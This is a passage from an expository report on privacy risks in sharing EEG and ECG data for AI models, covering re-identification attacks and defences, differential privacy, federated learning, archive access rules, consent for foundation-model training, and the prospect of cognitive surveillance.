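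L = w₁·L(sleep) − w₂·L(identity) + w₃·L(distance).

The first term is the error of a program that stages sleep, and the second is the error of a program that recognises people. The minus sign rewards the network for raising the second program's error. The third term keeps the new waveform close to the old one, and the weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each term counts.

The recognition program correctly identified 86% of the original samples but only 3% of the rewritten ones, the same as guessing. Sleep staging accuracy fell from 78% to 76%. The researchers then trained a new recognition program on the rewritten recordings, and it identified 65% of them. The network had learned to prevent recognition by one particular program, but most of the identifying information was still in the recordings.

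The second test is the proper one because an attacker can adapt to the defence after the data is released. A hospital has to choose its defence before release and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker can study the release for years, read the paper that describes the defence and train a new program. Training requires some protected recordings labelled by person. The participant codes in many datasets provide such labels, and if the protection software is public, the attacker can make more labelled examples by running named recordings through it.

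Some people can also remain easy to recognise even when people are hard to recognise on average. Fuhrmeister and colleagues found several, and suggest leaving such people out of a release. But which people stood out depended partly on the sleep-staging program used in training, so a hospital could remove the wrong ones, and it would lose the data of everyone it removed.

Their method alters real recordings one at a time. A generative model can instead produce new recordings that have no direct link to any one patient. However, the model may reproduce parts of its training data, so developers need to test its output for near-copies. It may also leave out rare patterns, and a synthetic archive with few unusual seizures would be of little use to the researchers who most need to pool data.

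### Hiding identity in the signal

Mehlman and Narayanan, in *Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking*, try to remove identity while keeping the information needed for one chosen task. Their system, SAFE, works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns a short stretch of EEG into a list of features.
2. A second network gives each feature a weight, usually close to 0 or 1. It aims to suppress features that reveal more about the person than about the task. The weights are partly random, which makes the process harder to reverse.
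3. A decoder turns the remaining features back into an EEG signal.
4. During training, one classifier tries to perform the task on the new signal and another tries to recognise the person. The system learns to help the first and hinder the second.

SAFE was tested against three attackers. The "unmasking" attacker has a program trained on ordinary recordings of the same people and applies it to the protected dataset. The "inference" attacker trains a program on the protected dataset, using its participant codes, then looks for the same people in a separate, unprotected collection. In the "open eval" scenario, anyone can run recordings through SAFE, so the attacker can both train and test on protected data.

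| Task (number of people) | Guessing | No defence | Unmasking | Inference | Open eval | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements (105) | 1% | 96% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 83%, 81% |
| Imagined movements (9) | 11% | 99% | 19% | 16% | 69% | 49%, 47% |
| Imagined movements (52) | 2% | 100% | 3% | 3% | 65% | 67%, 64% |
| Type of picture seen (121) | 1% | 88% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 68%, 57% |
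| Alcoholic or not (121) | 1% | 88% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 68%, 65% |

The first two attackers did little better than guessing. The third, which had access to SAFE, identified about two thirds of the samples in two of the datasets. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the software secret, but secrecy makes the data less useful to honest researchers. The task accuracies in the table assume that researchers can also run SAFE on their own recordings. Without that step, a program trained on protected hand-movement data was only 71% accurate on ordinary EEG. Mehlman and Narayanan did not test an attacker who knows SAFE's inner workings.

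They support the design with a result from information theory. If K people are equally likely and the protected features carry I bits of information about identity, then

P(wrong person) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K.

Less information about identity (I) means more errors for any attacker. But the training never measures I. It only makes one classifier fail, so it can't guarantee that others will. The limit on an attacker's accuracy is also loose. For 105 people, it would rule out only accuracies above about 15%, even if I were zero.

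The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that a dataset can hide who someone is and still reveal that the person is an alcoholic. The task in that row is to tell alcoholics from other people, so SAFE preserves that information by design.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan use a fixed calculation instead of a trained network. They start from a table of how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together, called a covariance matrix. Each person's matrices cluster around a personal average C̄ᵤ. If C̄ is the average for the whole group, and the two factor as C̄ = LLᵀ and C̄ᵤ = LᵤLᵤᵀ, the transformation

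W = L Lᵤ⁻¹

moves the person's average exactly onto the group's. A second step evens out how widely each person's matrices spread around that average. The program then adjusts the EEG to match the new matrices. Both steps are needed. Without the second, the best attacker still identified 63% of trials in a group of 54 people.

With both, plus some small refinements, the best of five attackers went from identifying people with 91% accuracy to 10% in that group, where guessing would give 2%. Among nine people, accuracy fell from 91% to 16%, where guessing would give 11%. This test was stricter than most because the attackers had retrained on protected recordings from one session and had to recognise people in another. Accuracy at recognising imagined movements fell by two percentage points in the larger group and seven in the smaller one.

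All five attackers relied on covariance, which the method changes. A neural network that used the waveform directly still identified the person in 38% of trials in the larger group and 83% in the smaller one. An earlier defence by Meng and colleagues cut the same kind of network's accuracy from 69% to 9%, but the best covariance attacker still reached 91%. Whether one release can resist both kinds of attack is an open question.

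The method also keeps only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz. That range works for decoding imagined movement, but it leaves out the slow waves that mark deep sleep. EEG protected this way would be a poor substitute for the original recordings in pretraining, which uses a much wider range of frequencies.

### Hiding identity in the embedding

A hospital that shares embeddings can alter those instead, most simply by adding random noise to every number. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai found that strong noise cut the share of embeddings matched to the right person to 26% for BIOT and 17% for LaBraM and EEGPT. Without noise, the rates ranged from 47% to 95%. Guessing would give 5%.

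The noise had less effect on what the embeddings revealed about the signal. Leakage of spectral features fell from 0.84 to 0.35 for BIOT, and with noise added it was still 0.31 and 0.22 for the other two models. Noise can blur the small differences between people while leaving larger patterns readable, such as the slow waves of sleep.

Tai also tested an attacker who knows how much noise the hospital added. If a number in the embedding normally varies by s² and the noise adds σ², the attacker multiplies it by

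s² / (s² + σ²),

which gives less weight to the numbers the noise has damaged most. On new people, a classifier that didn't know the noise level told sleep from waking with 80% accuracy, down from 91% without noise. Knowing the noise level raised this to 82%. Adapting helped far less here than it did against the rewritten sleep recordings, because the noise had left most of the information in place to begin with.

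Simpler changes were weaker still. Compressing each embedding to 16 numbers left identification at 77%, and randomly deleting numbers left it at 67%.

Another approach removes only the parts of an embedding that distinguish people. An embedding is a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space separate one person from another. If u₁ to uₘ are m such directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the program replaces each embedding z with

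z′ = z − Σ (z·uⱼ)uⱼ.

Bindra tried this on the 15-person emotion network. Removing 12 directions lowered the linear classifier's accuracy in identifying people from 48% to about 30% without lowering the accuracy of emotion recognition, which makes this the most encouraging result for embeddings. But 30% is still well above the 7% expected from guessing, and the protection depended on which classifier the attacker used. The accuracy of a random forest, another type of classifier, fell only from 37% to 34%. The size of the improvement also varied widely between the three runs.

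Tai's and Bindra's results are compatible. Bindra measured how well the embeddings identified people, and Tai's noise also made identification less accurate. Neither defence removed all the identifying information, and Bindra did not test whether the edited embeddings still revealed things like sleep stage.

Developers can also discourage a model from learning identity. In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) trained an EEG model at Apple, used a second network to identify people from its embeddings, and penalised the model whenever the identification was correct. Identification among 16 people fell from 89% to 73%, which is still high, and even an untrained network's embeddings allowed 56%. Privacy and usefulness don't always conflict, since accuracy at recognising four imagined movements rose from 47% to 50%, probably because the model relied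 less on differences between people that were irrelevant to the task.

### Differential privacy

All of these defences depend on guesses about the attacker. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn from one person's participation. Let M be a computation that includes some randomness, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

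P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. When ε is zero, the results are equally likely with or without Maria Keller's data. As ε grows, the results can depend more on her data. Delta (δ), often set to one in 100,000, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's data is in the training set. The table shows how sure the attacker could become after seeing the model, ignoring δ.

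| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But a model with an ε of 8 has a weak formal guarantee, even if no known attack succeeds against it.

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. Some guarantees cover a single window of signal. An hour of EEG contains 360 ten-second windows, so the limit on privacy loss for the whole person can be up to 360 times as large. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, therefore define the guarantee for each patient.

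The guarantee also covers only the effect of including a person's recordings in the training data. A private model can still learn from other patients' recordings to detect epilepsy in Maria Keller's new recording.

The most direct way to apply differential privacy is to add noise to the data before release. For one common method, the amount of noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change the released numbers. Muhaimin and Nagarajan calculated a Δ of 44 for their covariance matrices, whose typical entries are about 1/22. Even with an ε of 10, the noise would be nearly 100 times as large as the entries. In their test on nine people, accuracy in recognising four imagined movements fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Attackers still identified the person in 22% to 34% of trials.

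Researchers can avoid this loss by using less noise, but the guarantee then weakens or disappears. *E-MagDiP* (2026) describes using radio interference to add noise to ordinary EEG headsets. The noise had little effect on accuracy in a trial with ten people, but the reported ε is 38.12 for 100 participants, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 36 quadrillion. Sadiq and Toorani tested one type of noise at levels they chose, and separately calculated how much noise a formal guarantee would require. A hospital should therefore ask for the value of ε and how the researchers calculated it, rather than rely on the words "differentially private".

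Developers more often add the noise during training. At each step, the program calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, sums the changes and adds random noise to the total. It also keeps a running total of ε, because each step reveals a little more.

Tai used this method to train small classifiers on LaBraM's embeddings to tell sleep from waking:

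| ε | Accuracy | Leakage (accuracy above the controls) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.2% | 40.1 points |
| 8 | 91.1% | 39.9 points |
| 4 | 90.9% | 40.0 points |
| 1 | 64.2% | 11.9 points |

At 4 and 8, the classifiers remained accurate but the leak was unchanged. At 1, the leak shrank but the classifiers became nearly useless. Tai concludes that none of the tested defences stopped the leak while keeping the embeddings useful.

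For private training, however, this result was almost inevitable, because the useful task and the sensitive attribute were both "asleep or awake". Any defence that hid the attribute had to damage the task. Private training also protects the people whose data trained the classifier, but it doesn't change the embeddings, which someone else could still use to train an ordinary classifier. The result is a good reason not to rely on private training to protect embeddings, but it is little evidence of how well the method protects the people in a training set.

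### Training without moving the data

In federated learning, recordings stay where they were made. A coordinator sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on local patients and returns only the updated parameters. The coordinator averages these, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data:

w = Σ (nₕ/N) wₕ,

where wₕ is the model from hospital h, nₕ is its number of training samples and N is the total. It then sends the average back for another round.

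Federated learning avoids creating a central archive that someone could copy or steal. But Sadiq and Toorani explain that an attacker who sees one hospital's model update can sometimes reconstruct the recordings behind it. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by combining the updates so that the coordinator sees only their total. The finished model can still leak training data, as any trained model can, so developers may need differential privacy as well.

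*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) measured how much performance drops when differential privacy is added to federated learning. Without differential privacy, the better of two models ranked an abnormal ECG above a normal one 74% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With differential privacy at an ε of 1, this fell to 61%. The paper describes the method as suitable for screening large populations because the added noise didn't ruin the results for any type of heart problem. But the model scored only about 45% for one type, worse than guessing, which the paper attributes to the signal rather than the noise.

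Federated learning also has practical drawbacks. Every hospital needs computers, technical staff and recordings in a compatible format. A patient treated at two hospitals is counted twice unless the hospitals can spot the duplicate. Sadiq and Toorani propose using a secret key that turns the same patient number into the same code at every hospital. They warn against releasing that code with the data, because outsiders could use it to link the records too. Outside scientists also lose one of the main benefits of an open archive, the ability to inspect the recordings for errors.

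### Deciding who gets access

Since the technical defences are incomplete, archives also limit who can use their data and how.

| Form of access | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Many OpenNeuro datasets | Very little once the data is public |
| Registration or signed form | The Temple University Hospital EEG archive | Anonymous use |
| Training and a data use agreement | The hospital database MIMIC-IV | Use by people who won't accept the rules |
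| Secure online analysis | UK Biobank | Most copying of individual records |

Archives can combine these levels. PhysioNet lets anyone download the ECGs in MIMIC-IV-ECG, but requires a training course and a signed agreement for the matching hospital records. Scagnetto's results suggest that an attacker could find someone's ECG in the open collection, but they would still need approval to read the rest of that person's record. This division makes sense if the waveform reveals less than the hospital record, though better programs for reading ECGs will narrow the gap.

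A data use agreement typically forbids users to identify anyone or pass the data on. Misuse can be punished, but the agreement can't physically prevent it. Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, used genetic data from a study of young people's development for research on race and intelligence. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved his access for a different purpose. The NIH suspended his access, and the university dismissed him in 2022, after the research had been published.

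Carelessness may be a more common problem than bad intentions. In the 2026 exposure of UK Biobank records, approved researchers had put data files online with their analysis code, apparently by mistake, according to press reports. UK Biobank had already moved most new work onto its own online platform in 2024, so that researchers could take away results but not individual records, but it could not retrieve copies downloaded earlier. These cases involved genetic and general health data, but an EEG archive that relies on signed agreements has the same weakness.

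AI has created new ways to break a data use agreement. In 2023, PhysioNet told users of its restricted data that sending records to an online chatbot could count as sharing them with a third party. In 2025, NIH told users of its restricted genetic data not to share generative AI models trained on it, since the models might reveal some of that data. The NIH rule treats a model's weights much like the data itself. Most developers of EEG models don't treat weights this way, and many publish theirs for anyone to download.

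Developers could instead release a model in stages. A developer might first run the model on its own servers and return only the answer to a specific question, such as a sleep stage. It could then give embeddings or weights to researchers who sign an agreement, and publish the weights only if attacks on them fail. This order makes sense because embeddings reveal more than a single answer does, and a developer can withdraw access to its servers but can't recall published weights. Aguelal and Palmieri recommend testing for re-identification before releasing an ECG dataset, and the same rule makes sense for models. The test should use the strongest attack available, and developers would have to repeat it as attacks improve.

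### What restrictions cost

Kibsgaard and colleagues argue that sharing data openly speeds up research, makes results easier to check and gets more value from each study. They regard making the most of a study as an ethical duty to its participants, who gave their time and accepted some risk. Even so, participants may not have agreed to every later use of their data.

Privacy research itself depends on open data. Tai, Bindra, Muhaimin and Nagarajan, and Mehlman and Narayanan all used public recordings to find weaknesses or test defences. If only hospitals and companies could run these tests, outsiders would find it harder to challenge claims that a dataset or model is safe.

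Restrictions are hardest on small laboratories. A student or small clinic may not have the lawyers to sign agreements or the staff to run secure computers that a large university has. UK Biobank has charged standard fees of £3,000 to £9,000 per project, with discounts for students and researchers in poorer countries, and charges separately for computing on its platform. Large companies can avoid many of these obstacles by collecting recordings from their own customers. Closing public archives could therefore leave the most powerful models to companies whose data outsiders cannot examine.

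Some security policies exclude whole research communities, however careful the individual researchers are. In April 2025, NIH closed its restricted archives to institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The rule applies to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where LaBraM, one of the most widely studied EEG models, was developed. It doesn't cover open datasets.

Shahi and colleagues retrained REVE on openly licensed recordings, showing that researchers can do without the restricted archives for some purposes. But open collections may contain too few patients with rare conditions, who stand to gain the most from pooled data but are also the easiest to identify in a table.

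## Did the people recorded agree to this use?

The people whose recordings now train AI models agreed to very different things. Some volunteered for a single experiment, some allowed any future research, and others only came to a hospital for a test. A hospital can remove a patient's name from an EEG, restrict access to the recording and make every user sign an agreement without asking the patient whether they want to share it.

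### How recordings become available

| Route | What the person typically hears | Who decides on later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The recording is for one study, such as a trial of a sleep drug | The person, because researchers must ask again |
| Broad consent | Researchers may reuse the recording in studies they can't yet describe | The archive or a committee |
| Ethics-board waiver | Nothing about research, because doctors made the recording for medical care | The ethics board, then the archive |
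| Terms of service | The company may use the data for research or to improve its products | The company |

Specific consent gives people the most control, but researchers who want to reuse a recording have to find each person and ask again. With broad consent, researchers only have to ask once.

An ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) can waive consent for research on old records if the risk is low and asking everyone would be impractical. Canadian researchers showed in 2004 how much asking for consent can distort a dataset. Only 39% of eligible stroke patients joined a national registry in its first phase, and 51% in its second. About 7% of patients who joined died in hospital, compared with 22% of those who didn't join. The sickest patients were often the hardest to ask, so relying on consent made strokes look much less deadly than they are.

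A data use agreement is different from consent. It binds the researcher who downloads a recording, and the person recorded usually never sees it. Hanley and colleagues point out that these agreements and the original consent forms vary widely. Some ban re-identification, while others allow any future research on health and disease, sometimes including commercial use.

Developers also combine recordings obtained in different ways. *REVE* drew on 92 datasets. Hanley and colleagues imagine a model trained on sessions from a meditation app, data from a study of cognitive decline, and epilepsy recordings that patients gave for medical research. If the developers publish the model, it is unclear which source's terms apply to people who download it.

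### The Temple University Hospital archive

The Temple archive matters most because so many models depend on it. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (Portmann and Morishima, 2026) found that 12 of 19 studies of EEG foundation models had used it for pretraining. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* used it as recently as August 2026.

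Obeid and Picone's team built the archive described in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* (2016) by copying old hospital EEGs from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs and pairing each one with the neurologist's written report. The first release covered 16,986 sessions from 10,874 people, from babies to patients over 90.

The university's ethics board approved the work. The team removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names and dates of birth, and replaced each patient's hospital number with a random code. It kept an offline key that links the codes to the patients.

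Obeid and Picone do not report whether the patients consented or the board waived consent. A waiver seems more likely, since the team used recordings up to 14 years old and the paper mentions no attempt to contact patients. Either way, nobody who had an EEG in 2002 could have agreed specifically to this use, because the first influential EEG foundation model, BENDR, appeared in 2021.

Machine learning was nevertheless the purpose of the archive from the start. The US military research agency DARPA was among its funders, and Obeid and Picone cited the arrival of consumer headsets as one reason the field needed better EEG software. The Neural Engineering Data Consortium's *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources* page permits both research and commercial use. Companies that train models on the recordings are therefore doing what the archive's creators intended, although the patients had come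 for a diagnosis.

The rules for users have become stricter. In 2016 a user needed only a valid email address, and each recording came with a report on the patient's history and medication. Users must now sign a form, and the Neural Engineering Data Consortium tracks who downloads the data. It no longer distributes the reports, although it will search them on behalf of users who send in a suitable program. Researchers who downloaded the early releases may still have the reports.

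The form issued by the Neural Engineering Data Consortium (2025) sets five conditions. Users must:

- credit the source;
- not pass the recordings on;
- make no attempt to re-identify anyone;
- use the data only for research and technology development, and never maliciously;
- delete the data when they have finished.

None of these conditions mentions trained models. A company that deletes the recordings can apparently keep a model trained on them and publish its weights, and people who download the weights never sign the form. Hanley and colleagues describe a possible result, in which an academic team releases a model intended for clinical use and a surveillance firm turns it into a tool for tracking employees' stress and attention. The firm would probably describe its product as technology development, which the form allows.

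In *EEGM2*, Hong, Mackellar and Ghane (2025) of the headset company Emotiv trained a model on recordings from 2,383 people in the Temple archive. In other training runs, they used small datasets made with Emotiv headsets, each covering between 13 and 59 people. Hanley and colleagues cite this as an example of a company combining patients' data with its own, but the two were used in separate runs. The researchers wanted a model small enough to run on a headset, but they do not name any product that uses it. The paper therefore shows that a company used patients' recordings for its own research, but not that the recordings helped to build a product.

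### Children's recordings

All participants in the Healthy Brain Network consent to open sharing, according to its *Phenotypic Data* page. The study recruits people aged 5 to 21 in the New York area and gives them free mental health and learning evaluations. Families can read on the Child Mind Institute's *Healthy Brain Network* page that the study shares de-identified data with scientists around the world to improve diagnosis and treatment. The study's files also include assent forms, which record a child's own agreement alongside a parent's permission.

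Most of the Healthy Brain Network's data carries a licence that allows commercial use. The network bars such use for a subset that includes the EEGs of 458 people, so an archive can evidently track different permissions for different participants. Researchers must sign an agreement to get the detailed files, which cover diagnoses, family stress, trauma and drug use, but they do not need an ethics board's approval.

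In October 2026, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou presented a model in *BrainCodes* that was trained on about 820 hours of these recordings from 1,131 participants. Avramidis did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The team also tested the model on EEG from the Muse headband. In simulations with only four electrodes, the model kept 91% of its usual performance on average. Recordings from a study of children's mental health can therefore help develop software for consumer headbands. A 2025 competition used the study's EEGs for a purpose closer to the study's stated aim, asking entrants to predict a score for behavioural problems.

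Taken literally, consent to open sharing covers both uses. But parents who agreed in 2017 to help improve diagnosis and treatment may not have expected their child's EEG to help build a commercial product.

Parents give permission because a young child can't yet make the decision, which is a good reason to ask the child once they can. A child who was ten in 2017, for example, turned 18 in 2025. Researchers on the ABCD Study, which follows American children into adulthood, do ask again. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Adult Participant* consent form reminds participants that they joined at nine or ten with a parent's permission and invites them to continue as adults.

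A study that sees the same people every year can more easily ask them for consent again when they turn 18. The Healthy Brain Network describes how families consent to data sharing but doesn't mention asking participants again at 18. US guidance generally doesn't require researchers to ask again if they can no longer identify the participants.

An 18-year-old who objected could ask the study to leave their data out of future releases. But the open licences on existing copies are irrevocable, and models such as BrainCodes would already have been trained on the recordings. The privacy risk from the EEG itself may fade, because brain activity changes greatly during childhood and a recording made at age five would probably be hard to match to one made in adulthood, but a childhood diagnosis in the accompanying files would remain just as sensitive.

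### What headset buyers accept

In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. It concluded that 29 appeared to have access to users' brain data with no meaningful limits. Just over half explicitly let users withdraw consent. Fourteen let users delete their data, but some of those offered this only to people in the European Union.

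The foundation campaigns for laws to protect brain data, so it has an interest in the result. It also studied what the policies allowed, which may be more than the companies did. But the policies matter even if a company has behaved well so far, because a new owner could use every right they grant. Hanley and colleagues describe sharing and retention rights which show that broad terms were still common in 2026.

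In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Emotiv's chief executive, Le, writes that the company gave users the opportunity to share de-identified data, and that it now has the largest EEG dataset in the world. Inviting users to share their data is better than collecting it automatically, provided that they can refuse and still use the headset. How clearly the company explains what it will do with the data also matters. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data of a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The company argued that he had accepted its terms, but the court held that using his data for research required his express consent.

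Accepting a long document is weak evidence that someone knows what it contains. In one experiment, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. The terms allowed the network to share their data with employers and required them to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

### Can anyone consent to open-ended use?

Hanley and colleagues argue that older technology unintentionally protected people. Developers needed recordings with the seizures marked to build a seizure detector, so those recordings mostly ended up in seizure-detection software. With foundation models, the same recordings can contribute to almost any product.

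This is a real change, although the old protection was never complete, because anyone with a recording could add new labels to it. Even before foundation models existed, data could serve unexpected purposes, as the experiment that tried to detect alcoholism from the features used by login systems shows.

**Unknown inferences.** When Maria Keller had her EEG in 2019, no doctor could have told her what a program might infer from it in 2030. Defenders of broad consent reply that people regularly agree to things they can't fully predict, including surgery. A consent form can include a warning that future programs may detect illnesses nobody was looking for, even if it can't list them. This reply is reasonably convincing for medical research, where most of the unknowns are about what scientists will find, but less so for foundation models, because the person also doesn't know who will use the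 model or what for.

Unlike someone answering interview questions, a person whose brain activity is being recorded can't choose what to disclose. An EEG recorded to look for epilepsy also shows whether the patient was drowsy, and it may reveal their sex. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the information needed for one purpose from the rest of the signal.

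The same is true of a blood sample, and few people conclude that patients can't consent to giving blood. Scalp EEG also reveals little about what someone is thinking. The argument therefore supports limiting what others may infer from an EEG more than it supports rejecting consent. It is more persuasive for implants, because they can record for months and researchers have decoded imagined words from their recordings.

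**Withdrawal.** Research participants can usually leave a study at any time, but this right becomes weaker as copies spread.

| Where Maria Keller's EEG is | What can happen if she objects |
|---|---|
| Her medical records | The hospital normally keeps it for her care |
| The archive | Staff can delete it if they still have the key to her code |
| Other researchers' computers | The archive can ask them to delete it but can't easily check |
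| A model on the developer's servers | The developer can retrain the model without her EEG |
| Published model weights | Nobody can recall the copies |

Retraining an EEG model is more realistic than retraining a large chatbot because it takes far less computing power. A developer could collect withdrawal requests and retrain a few times a year. Developers can also divide the training data among several smaller models and retrain only the one that used the withdrawn recording, though this may make the combined system less accurate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further and required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Withdrawal after training is therefore often possible, at some expense, even when a developer says it isn't.

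One person's withdrawal would barely change a large model. Twenty minutes of EEG is one part in 180,000 of the 60,000 hours used to train REVE. This suggests that retraining without that person's data would usually bring little privacy benefit, although membership tests on ECG models have exposed some individuals. People may also want to withdraw because they object to what the model does, and that objection applies however small their contribution was.

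**Pressure to agree.** The Council of Europe draft treats consent as invalid if people have no genuine choice or would suffer for refusing. An employee whose manager hands out headsets may fear that refusing will count against them, even if the company promises it won't. A patient who has just had a seizure may worry that refusing will affect their care. The draft therefore recommends that hospitals keep consent to treatment separate from consent to data use, so that neither depends on the other.

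Free evaluations can create milder pressure. A private assessment of a child's learning difficulties can cost thousands of dollars in the US, so some parents who dislike the data sharing may accept it to get a free one. Their consent still has some value because they receive a real benefit and can decline. A study can reduce the pressure by letting families take part without agreeing to open sharing.

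### The case for reuse without new consent

If Temple had to obtain fresh consent from every patient, it would probably lose most of its archive, because many patients will have moved and some will have died. Judging by the Canadian stroke registry, the remaining recordings would probably also give a misleading picture of the disease. People with epilepsy have much to gain from better seizure detection, so it would be odd to protect them in a way that prevented it.

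This argument is strong for a system that reads EEG in intensive care, but much weaker for a headband that rates concentration. The retraining of REVE on openly licensed data suggests that some developers may not need the clinical archives. However, an open licence sets out only what the archive permits, so it doesn't show that the people recorded agreed to AI training.

Reuse can wrong people without identifying them, so the lack of known victims of re-identification is only a partial defence of it. Hanley and colleagues cite a case involving blood samples. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The consent form had referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. The university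 paid $700,000 in a 2010 settlement and returned the remaining samples. Better de-identification would not have resolved the tribe's objection, which was to what the researchers studied.

Ethics committees can also protect people when consent can't, but they can only judge the uses they see. Under the Council of Europe draft, research may sometimes proceed on a legal basis other than consent, with safeguards such as ethical review. Committees can understand technical risks better than most participants, and they can keep reviewing new projects for years after a person has signed a form. Temple's board approved the archive, but the data form doesn't require developers to return to the board before releasing a model.

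Committees can also interpret a promise differently from the people who relied on it. While recruiting volunteers, UK Biobank said that insurers would not have access to their data. *The Observer* reported in 2023 that UK Biobank had approved several projects involving companies from the insurance sector. UK Biobank replied that its promise covered identifiable data and that volunteers had agreed to health research by companies. Both statements may be true, but some volunteers probably thought the promise was broader.

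### What participants want

Most people who take part in medical research seem willing to share their data. In a 2018 survey of 771 participants in US clinical trials, 93% said they were very or somewhat likely to let university scientists use their data, and 82% said the same about scientists at for-profit companies. Fewer than 8% thought the possible harms of sharing outweighed the benefits.

In a larger survey in 2017, researchers described a biobank to about 13,000 Americans. Some read that they would give broad consent, while others read that they could choose which kinds of research to allow. About 66% were willing to join, and the type of consent made no significant difference. This is good evidence that broad consent doesn't put most people off, but it doesn't show that they would accept every use made under it.

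People can react strongly when they learn late that their data may be shared. In 2021 the National Health Service announced a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors in England for research and planning. More than a million people opted out of data sharing in one month, and the government postponed the plan.

None of these studies covered the use of EEG to train a general-purpose model, and people may feel differently about brain recordings. Their results also show that many people can disagree even when a majority supports sharing. If 18% of Temple's 14,000 patients were unwilling to share data with companies, as in the 2018 survey, that would be about 2,500 people. This is only an illustration, because the survey was of trial volunteers, who are probably more willing to share than ordinary patients.

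### How to ask better

**Dynamic consent** lets people see how researchers use their data and change their choices online. RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, has used it. The approach suits long-running studies and headset companies, whose users already have accounts. It would do little for Temple's older patients, because the hospital would first have to find them. Some people would also ignore the messages, and the study would have to decide what their silence meant. If researchers can't describe every purpose at the start, the Council of Europe draft suggests a simpler version, in which they ask for consent in stages as the work develops.

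**Clearer wording** costs much less. Hanley and colleagues recommend that new consent forms replace vague references to future research with an explicit account of AI training. The form should explain that a model may serve many fields, that others may adapt it for unknown purposes, and that some of these may be commercial and unrelated to medicine. It should also cover re-identification and withdrawal. A form might read:

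> We may use your recording to train AI models. Other people may adapt these models for purposes we can't predict, including commercial products that have nothing to do with health. We will remove your name, but someone with another recording of you might still recognise this one as yours. If you change your mind, we will delete your recording from our archive, but we can't remove it from models already published.

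This wording is invented, but a hospital could use something like it now. The Temple archive was adding about 2,500 sessions a year in 2016, and asking new patients is far easier than tracing old ones. Better wording still can't help someone who has no real choice. Separate boxes for medical research, commercial products and publication of a model would also give people more control than a single box for accepting everything.

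**Data trusts** would move some decisions from individuals to trustees with a duty to act for the people recorded. The trustees could negotiate with developers, refuse a workplace-monitoring project and demand that a company retrain its model after people withdraw. One patient has little power to do any of this. In the Swiss cooperative MIDATA, which works on a related principle, members decide individually whether to share their data and collectively how to run the organisation. It is difficult to choose trustees who represent all the contributors, including those who object to popular projects. A trust also has little power over recordings that anyone can already download.

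Hanley and colleagues propose baseline safeguards for existing archives. They say developers should check the original consent and data use terms, flag any dataset whose terms were not written with foundation models in mind, and avoid it unless they obtain further authorisation or have a robust justification. Applied strictly, this would flag most EEG recordings made before 2021, so the effect of the safeguards largely depends on what counts as a robust justification, which Hanley and colleagues leave open. An ethics board that includes patients could reasonably approve a seizure detector and refuse a tool for monitoring employees, but the archive would then need terms that restrict the use of models trained on the recordings as well as the recordings themselves.

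Hanley and colleagues suggest that developers who combine datasets with different terms follow the strictest ones for now. A developer who added the Healthy Brain Network's 458 restricted EEGs to the Temple archive would then have to rule out commercial use of the whole model. Most companies would leave those EEGs out, which is the purpose of the restriction. The rule does less for patients such as those in the Temple archive, because the archive set the terms, which may not reflect anything the patients chose. The hospital could publish a list of the models trained on its recordings and let these patients opt out, using the key it stored offline to find the entries of anyone who objects.

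## Could people be monitored against their will?

Even if a person refuses to share recordings, an employer, school or police force may insist on making them. Yu and colleagues, who developed the EEG model NeurIPT, warn in their paper of "unauthorized cognitive surveillance or profiling". They also describe EEG as a source of objective markers of thinking and emotion, and list decoding mental states among the tasks NeurIPT does well. Surveillance would rely on the same ability as the intended uses. For example, a headset that uses a model to detect when its wearer is getting tired could also report this to the wearer's employer.

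Papers on similar models tend to focus on making them accurate and practical. Hong and colleagues wanted EEGM2 to be small enough for a headset, and Avramidis and colleagues tested BrainCodes with only four electrodes. Both results would also help someone building a surveillance tool, though neither team was doing so. Hanley and colleagues, who write about governance, warn of this more concretely with the example of a surveillance firm that adapts an academic model to track employees.

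"Cognitive surveillance" could mean forcing a prisoner to wear electrodes, using a customer's headband data in court, or measuring a passenger's pulse with a camera. These cases need different technology, and some are much closer to reality than others.

### What the technology requires

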